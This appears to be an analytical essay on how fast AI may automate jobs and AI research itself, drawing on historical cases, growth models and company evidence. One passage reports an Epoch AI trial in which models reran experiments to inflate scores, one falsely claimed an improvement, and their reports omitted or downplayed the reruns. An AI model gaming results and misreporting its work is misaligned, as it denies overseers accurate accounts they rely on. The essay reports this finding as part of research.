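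These two records are compatible, because job loss depends both on how much work machines take over and on how much of that work turns into lost jobs. Suppose a forecaster expects machines to take over 20 percent of tasks and half of that work to turn into lost jobs, which makes a loss of 10 percent. If machines take over 40 percent but only a tenth of that work turns into lost jobs, the loss is 4 percent. The forecaster has predicted more than twice the actual job loss despite underestimating the machines' capability by half. The fraction that turns into lost jobs can also rise later, as it did for tellers when customers got banking apps. If it rises to half, the loss becomes 20 percent.

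Exaggerated forecasts in the past are a poor reason to expect small job losses in the future. The forecasts about trucks and scans failed partly because the machines weren't ready. Driverless trucks now haul freight in Texas, and software is allowed to clear some mammograms on its own in the European Union.

AI companies' revenue is some evidence on *f*, since firms don't keep paying for tools they find useless, but even large revenue can go with a small effect on the economy. If AI companies earned $100 billion a year, that would be less than 0.1 percent of world output, which is well over $100 trillion a year. If customers got three dollars of value for each dollar they paid, their net gain would be under 0.2 percent of world output. Even with ten times the revenue, it would be under 2 percent.

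### When other occupations shrink too

Schickling argues that AI is still in its "ATM phase", in which it does some of people's tasks without changing how work is organised, and that fears of large job losses are probably overblown. But the history of bank tellers is only partly reassuring, because banking apps followed cash machines and teller jobs then declined steeply. Cotton weaving also shrank after a century of growth. If AI is in its ATM phase, current employment figures are little help in predicting what comes after it.

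Those declines hurt less because other occupations were growing. Young women who would have become telephone operators found work as typists, secretaries and waitresses. Britain's handloom weavers had few other jobs to go to, and their pay collapsed. AI can affect many kinds of office work at once, including some of the jobs those young women took. TechInformed reports that BLS projects employment to fall 34 percent among word processors and typists and 26 percent among data entry keyers by 2035. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that a worker's real exposure can be higher than their occupation's score if the jobs they could most easily move to are also exposed.

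The number of people who need new work depends on how many occupations shrink together. If an occupation with 1 percent of all workers loses a fifth of its jobs, other occupations have to absorb 0.2 percent of the workforce. If occupations with 30 percent of workers lose a fifth of theirs, the others have to absorb 6 percent, or about 10 million Americans, and must grow by nearly 9 percent. The United States added almost 17 million jobs between 2015 and 2025, so absorbing 10 million people in a decade is possible. But BLS expects the country to add only 5.9 million jobs by 2035, more than a third of them in health care and social assistance, and a laid-off claims adjuster may not want to become a home care aide or be able to afford the lower pay.

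The speed of an occupation's decline matters as much as its size. At least 8 percent of tellers leave the occupation each year, judging by the number of replacements that BLS expects banks to need, so banks could halve the number of tellers in about eight years without dismissing anyone. The actual fall of almost half took 18 years, from 2007 to 2025. A decline that slow mostly hurts people who would have taken the job and have to look elsewhere. If an occupation shrinks faster than people leave it, employers have to dismiss experienced staff, and if many occupations shrink that fast together, those people will compete with the young for the same openings.

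## What the cases imply for takeoff speed

Takeoff speed can mean how quickly AI goes from doing a modest part of human work to far exceeding human ability, or how quickly it transforms economic growth. The two could happen years apart, because a model that can do a job changes little until firms, customers and regulators let it do that job. The history of weavers, tellers and pilots helps us judge how fast a technology changes output once it works, but is a poor guide to how fast the technology will improve.

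AI has improved very fast. The evaluation group METR times tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives that length as 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. This is a 1,400-fold increase, or a doubling every four or five months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) adds that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

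Progress on ordinary office work is less impressive. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models scored 65 percent. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Someone has to find and fix the model's mistakes, so a model that scores 65 percent can save much less than 65 percent of the labour.

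### Slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the general case for slow change. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and divides its progress into invention, innovation and diffusion, each with its own pace. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people then adopt the products and reorganise their work. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the language model as an example of an invention and the AI code editor as a product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag behind what AI can do by decades, and they consider exam and benchmark scores poor predictors of economic impact.

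Several of the cases fit a slow takeoff. AT&T took almost sixty years to replace its manual exchanges, and airliners that can land themselves still carry two pilots.

Other changes were much faster. Freelance translators on one platform lost work within months of ChatGPT's release, and the number of full-time bank tellers halved in twelve years. Translators' clients could switch to a chatbot and bank customers to an app, whereas AT&T first had to change much of its system. Diffusion therefore seems to be slow mainly where an organisation has to change much of how it works or a regulator has to approve the change, and many uses of AI require neither.

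*AI as Normal Technology* also has critics who accept that change will be gradual. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude from gradual effects that AI is like earlier technologies, since a slow transformation can still differ in kind from any before it. The history of cotton supports this objection, because mechanised weaving took most of a century to spread through the economy but was still a major change for handloom weavers.

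### Weak links

Suppose that machines do a share *s* of the work on a product instantly, that each unit still needs the same amount of the remaining work, and that all the workers move to that remaining work. Output per hour can then rise to at most

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times its old level. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The limit is 2 times when half the work becomes instant, 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent.

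Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the whole economy on a similar idea. Every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of others, so the tasks that improve least hold back total output. Jones and Tonetti call these weak links. How tightly they bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. If tasks that make up a share *s* of costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises to

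$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

times its old level. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ, based on past data. The results are lower than Amdahl's limit because the workers whose tasks disappeared do not move to the remaining ones:

| Share of work that becomes instant | Limit if workers move to the remaining work | Jones and Tonetti's gain if they don't (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 1.3 times |
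| 90 percent | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 7.2 times |

The two formulas agree when σ is one half. At that value, infinitely productive software would add about 2 percent to GDP, because software is about 2 percent of GDP. Automating all office work, which makes up a third of GDP, would add 18 percent at σ = 0.3. The 18 percent figure probably understates the long-run gain, since displaced office workers would eventually do other work.

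Weak links also make the end of the process abrupt. If the automated share of work rises by ten percentage points every year, then by Amdahl's law output rises by 12.5 percent in the second year, doubles in the ninth, and has no limit in the tenth. An economy could look sluggish for most of a takeoff and then change very quickly.

Jones and Tonetti simulated one case in which machines improve as they have across American business and another in which they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry. In the slower case, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the faster case, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, nears 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower case, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether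 machines will eventually do every task or leave 3 percent to people, so we can't tell from current growth figures which will happen.

The model depends on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic." From its answers, they estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

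Some critics accept that weak links limit growth but expect AI to automate tasks earlier than Jones allows for. On that basis, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI executives to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

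### The feedback through AI research

Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, published in 2023 by Open Philanthropy, estimates the time from when AI could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do all of them. His best guess was about three years. He estimated that reaching the second point needs roughly 10,000 times more effective compute than reaching the first, where effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Companies close the gap by buying more chips, designing better ones and improving algorithms, and AI increasingly helps with chip design and algorithms.

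If effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes four years. If AI's help with research doubles the pace halfway across, so that each later tenfold rise takes six months, the crossing takes three years. Like Jones and Tonetti, Davidson treats tasks as complementary, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research until near the end. His endpoint is also defined by what AI is able to do, so AI could reach it while a hospital is still waiting for Medicare to change its payment rules.

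The fastest scenarios need no extra chips. In a "software-only singularity", better AI finds better algorithms for the same computing power, which makes still better AI, and so on. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the idea in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Progress that would have taken ten years might take six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years, because he thinks there is too little evidence that the loop would continue for many rounds. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50 percent and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

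Erdil expects a slower start than Kokotajlo does, but the eventual change could be just as dramatic. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), he and Tamay Besiroglu found that growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They thought explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI reaches that point, but warned against confidence because the models had never been tested under such conditions.

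The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timelines in November 2026. Earlier that year he had put superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best people in every field, at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

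Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models struggled with school competitions, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He concedes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI is good at proofs and has shown little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. But he thinks this matters less for AI research, where companies want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter and do not need a theory of why it works. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers had its main ingredient, a technique called attention, before the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and one of his friends argues that they could have invented it two years earlier. An AI system that can work without rest and draw on every neighbouring field might find many such combinations.

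The argument is strongest for research questions that a small, quick experiment can settle. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but some of the most valuable ideas can only be shown to work in a very large training run, which no company can repeat thousands of times.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel calls it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all office jobs. He has long argued that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. His forecast therefore depends on AI research being easier to automate than accountancy or translation.

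### Evidence from inside AI companies

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) sets out the estimates:

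| Measure | Speed relative to earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR also found that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

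Outsiders cannot check the main reasons for these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published index is also a weak measure of the gap between ability and usefulness, since it covers tasks with clear answers. But METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

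*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if overall AI progress has doubled in speed, researchers must have sped up by much more. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and AI has mostly sped up the improvement of algorithms. For overall progress to double, algorithms must improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of it, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra therefore estimates that researchers have sped up by between 4 and 9 times, and raises this to about 10 because each further improvement is harder to find.

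Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times from AI, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. When staff reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, Redwood Research wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI was very unlikely to be worth as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

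METR's result is hard to reconcile with weak links that limit progress as much as those in Jones and Tonetti's economy. If researchers' time is half the cost of AI research and σ is 0.3, their formula implies that even infinitely fast researchers would improve algorithms only 35 percent faster, because the computing power for experiments would limit them. Doubling total progress requires algorithms to improve 150 to 200 percent faster, and even the lower estimate of 1.4 times requires 60 to 80 percent. Either METR's estimates are too high, or fast researchers can make up for scarce experiments, for instance by choosing better ones or running them on smaller models. If the second is true, σ is higher in AI research than in the economy as a whole, and historical data on automation understate how fast AI research can go.

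Other company figures are less clear. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that this share was under 1 percent in February. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and gave no other help, research could go at most 1.35 times as fast. To reach Cotra's tenfold speed-up, people would also have to do the other 74 percent more than seven times as fast.

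OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and OpenAI expects the pace of research to rise by less than its measures of agent use. The results in a November update were more uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished without help 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs the models.

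Independent tests have been harsher. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with a recent method invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip and no internet access.

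GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting earlier methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement, although it claimed one. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Newer models that had probably read the paper in training also fell short of its result, so part of the difficulty was in carrying out the idea, not only in having it.

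Epoch set a high bar. The human method is a published success, and many human researchers given the same budget would probably not have matched it either. The sample was also small, with one trial on one target. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different test, in which agents worked for six days on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors judged the answer. In two trials, the agents did all the engineering unaided, but the authors rejected both results.

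These findings are compatible with a doubling at Anthropic if people choose the ideas and agents do most of the rest, because research then speeds up a great deal even though AI still does poorly alone. Further gains would depend on the part that people keep. If choosing ideas and judging results is a tenth of researchers' work, research can speed up by at most 10 times, and by Cotra's estimate Anthropic may be near that limit. A single advance in models' judgment could then matter more than all the earlier gains in coding.

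Epoch AI has also divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and scored each from 0 to 5 for how far current models automate it. These scores measure AI researchers' exposure to automation, but do not show which task will become the bottleneck.

### Which cases apply to AI research

Many of the things that kept people in the other occupations are missing in an AI company.

| Case | What slowed the change | In AI research |
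|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, pilots | Rules that require a person | Almost no such rules |
| Radiologists | Liability for a missed diagnosis | A failed experiment costs money |
| Bank tellers | Customers who still came to the branch | The company is its own customer |
| Telephone operators | Equipment and billing that had to change together | Staff already work on computers |
| Truck drivers | Machines that failed in unusual conditions | Applies to open-ended research |
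| Software developers | Review of the extra code | Applies, and may be easing |
| Cotton weavers | People had enough cloth | Demand is far from satisfied, but ideas get harder to find |

The cases that depend on law, liability or customers apply least to AI research. People who train models don't need a license, and nobody outside the company has to trust an experiment before it runs. AI companies are also willing to pay far more for automation than most employers are. According to Patel, by the end of August the top 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers were using more than $7,000 of agents' work per person a day. Over 250 working days that comes to $1.75 million, about 13 times the median pay of an American software developer.

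Companies and governments could still create new rules. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination to slow the development of the most advanced models. Such a rule would resemble the crew rule for pilots, but its supporters would want to limit the technology rather than protect jobs.

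Software development is the closest case, since AI research is largely software work. In Chen and Stratton's study of ordinary firms, slow code review kept most of the agents' extra code from becoming finished software. The same could happen in research, where people have to check every result because of misleading reports like those in Epoch's trial. Anthropic's doubling suggests that it has so far avoided the worst of this slowdown. Its staff use more capable models than the firms in that study had by March 2026, and a benchmark score is quicker to check than a product. Ordinary software firms may also find it harder than AI companies to turn better code into something people want.

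Trucking suggests that the last few percent of a job's tasks can delay full automation. A truck that can drive itself on a clear highway but can't handle a closed lane still needs a driver. In the same way, a research agent that can do the engineering but can't choose the question still needs a researcher. Driverless trucks began regular runs eight years after Texas legally permitted them. AI research may be automated faster, because failed trials are inexpensive and harm nobody, so companies can run thousands of trials.

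Computing power for experiments could become the bottleneck, as weaving did when machines sped up cotton spinning. If agents write code almost instantly, researchers will wait for chips. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and their builders face the permits and labour shortages of the ordinary economy. The slow cases therefore still apply to AI research indirectly.

Employment is no better a signal of coming automation in AI research than in other occupations. AI companies could keep hiring researchers until shortly before a model could do the research without them, as the telephone industry did with operators in the 1920s.

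### From faster research to faster growth

Cash machines could pay out money and take deposits, but no improvement would have enabled them to advise small businesses. Workers whose jobs changed could move to tasks the machines couldn't do. An AI that can do those tasks too, and learn new ones as they appear, would remove that option. Once no tasks are left for people, complementarity stops protecting them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear.

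Many tasks that need a body, or that people want a person to do, stand between current AI and that point. Jones and Tonetti give as examples rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which is well short of rewiring a house. Laws could also require people for tasks that machines are able to do, as they have for radiologists and pilots. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, output in the model rises about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, and growth then slows to the pace at which people get better at those tasks.

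A permanent bottleneck limits how far output can rise, but output can still rise quickly up to that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu make this point in reply to the weak-links argument. If AI made 90 percent of the work in the economy instant over twenty years, and people moved to the remaining tenth, output could rise tenfold. That is growth of 12 percent a year, about six times the recent American rate. If output rose 2.7 times instead, Jones and Tonetti's lower figure, growth would be 5 percent a year.

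AI's slow spread through the economy also offers little reassurance about its dangers. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits but may bring the risks sooner, since breaking one link can be enough to break a chain. Someone who used a model with superhuman coding skill to attack the financial system would not need a licence, a willing customer or a reorganised firm.
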